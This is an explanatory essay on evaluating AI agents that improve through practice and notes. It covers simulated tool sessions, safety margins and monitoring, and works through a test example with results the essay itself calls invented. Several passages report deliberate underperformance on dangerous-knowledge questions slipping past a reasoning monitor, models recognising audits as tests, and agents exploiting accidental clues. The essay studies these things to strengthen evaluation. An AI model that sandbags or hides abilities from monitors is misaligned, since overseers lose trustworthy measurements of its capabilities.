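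An agent that uses tools is harder to simulate, because its next step depends on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested whether a third model could tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Without extra information, the simulation passed for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulating model was given the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A rate of about 50% would be expected if simulated and real sessions were indistinguishable.

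Replaying conversations is a good way to learn how a new model will behave in situations that already occur. It reveals little about what the model could learn through practice, because the model writes only one reply, so its choices never affect what happens next. The researchers also warn against relying on it when a model gains substantially new tools or permissions. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

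The method could be adapted to agents that keep notes. A company could copy the files its deployed agents have built up, with their operators' permission, and give them to the unreleased model before testing it. This would show how much the new model could do on its first day with other agents' experience, but not what it would learn for itself.

### The case that current methods cover most of the gap

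Testers already do a lot to draw out a model's capabilities before release. For some biology tests, OpenAI used a version of Astra without its usual training to refuse, and for others it counted every refusal as a correct answer. In the browser test, it gave the model web access, a high level of reasoning effort and dozens of helpers. Even after months of practice, an ordinary user's agent might not perform as well as a model tested this way.

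Companies also act before the evidence is conclusive. While still testing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. It later confirmed the classification. Because Critical is the highest category, practice can't take a model already in it past a threshold that evaluators have missed. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

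Monitoring can catch some of what evaluations before release miss. Monitoring during limited use led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, and the company now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools.

This argument is strong for browsers, command lines and other software that evaluators can obtain. It's weaker for private software and new machines. Epoch AI's warning that learning on the job would make dangerous abilities harder to find applies most strongly to these. They are also where it's hardest to avoid testing a model in isolation, which Anthropic's robotics researchers caution against.

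A safety margin makes up for missing practice only if it is at least as large as the gain from practice, and the gains measured so far vary widely. Practice added about 36 points to Fable 5's chess score and 71 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on high-precision robot tasks, while several models gained almost nothing. A margin of 10 points would have been too small for both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but a margin of 70 would put nearly every model over the threshold. Evaluators therefore need some measurement of the gain from practice to know how large the margin should be.

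Monitoring also can't fully replace measurement, because it detects only what an agent does and misses abilities that nobody has used yet. And pausing an agent can't take back what others have copied from it, as the speedrun showed.

### A test that includes practice

An example test measures whether an agent can operate an unfamiliar control system. Evaluators build a simulator with invented commands, and the threshold is 50% of tasks completed. All the results below are invented, but the prices are real.

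The model and scaffold stay the same throughout, and the scaffold includes a notes folder that starts empty. The agent attempts practice tasks one after another, learns the result of each and updates its notes. After 0, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 practice attempts, the evaluators pause it and give it 50 held-out tasks. It can read its notes during these tasks, but the evaluators discard anything it writes. They repeat the process five times, each time from an empty folder, so each checkpoint covers 250 held-out tasks.

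| Practice attempts | Held-out tasks completed, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 40 | 42% |
| 80 | 56% |
| 160 | 60% |

The evaluators decide in advance to report the ability as present if the average reaches 50% at any checkpoint. Checking several times makes a false alarm more likely, but for a dangerous ability a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss. They also decide to stop early if two checkpoints in a row each add fewer than five points. Stopping after one such checkpoint would have ended this test after ten attempts, with a score of 20%. Even the two-checkpoint rule can stop a test too early, since Opus 5.5's NetHack score jumped at the tenth round. If the budget runs out while scores are still rising, the evaluators should report that and not treat the last score as a limit.

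The runs vary widely around the average. After 160 attempts, the five runs score 22%, 64%, 68%, 72% and 74%. In the lowest-scoring run, the agent wrote a mistaken rule early on and never tested it again. An evaluator who did only one run might have got that one. Someone who wanted to misuse the agent could copy the notes from the best run to every other agent, so 74% is more relevant than the average for judging the risk of misuse. That figure is probably a little too high because it is the highest of five, so the evaluators should test those notes again on new tasks.

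Five more agents serve as a control group. They get the same budget to write and revise notes from the system's manual, but no results from practice tasks, and they complete 24% of the held-out tasks. About 6 points of the main group's 42-point gain could therefore have come from time to prepare, and the other 36 depended on practice with feedback.

To estimate the cost, suppose that each attempt uses 400,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output, including any work on the notes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One attempt then costs

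0.4 × $8 + 0.02 × $40 = $4.

| Part of the test | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, five runs | 800 | $3,200 |
| Held-out tasks at six checkpoints | 1,500 | $6,000 |
| Control group, including its held-out tasks | 1,050 | $4,200 |
| New tasks for the best notes | 100 | $400 |
| Total | 3,450 | $13,800 |

Testing only at first contact, on the same 250 tasks, would cost $1,000. The full test costs almost 14 times as much, which is still a small sum for a company that trains such models. Nearly half of that money goes to repeated held-out tests, so evaluators could save money by using fewer tasks at the early checkpoints.

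A practising agent has more chances than a new one to find an accidental clue, which could still spoil the result. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of a model inferred from a variable's name that exactly one of five candidates was correct. The held-out tasks should therefore come from a separate copy of the simulator, with different labels and file names.

The model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge without being caught, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this shows that it can hide an ability, not that it tends to. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. As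 cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this doesn't show how much its behaviour changed, or in which direction. A long, repetitive sandbox with regular tests is easy to recognise, so an agent whose scores stay flat with practice may have learned nothing or may be concealing what it learned.

Time is a tighter limit than money. Practice attempts have to happen in order because each one builds on the notes from the last, though all five runs can go on at once. A run of 160 attempts takes 80 hours if each attempt lasts half an hour, but more than six months if each lasts 29 hours, as Astra's first success against the browser did. Outside evaluators often have much less time than that. The UK AI Security Institute did not have time to complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra as an agent. For very long tasks, evaluators could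 allow three or four practice attempts and give the model notes from agents that have already done similar work.
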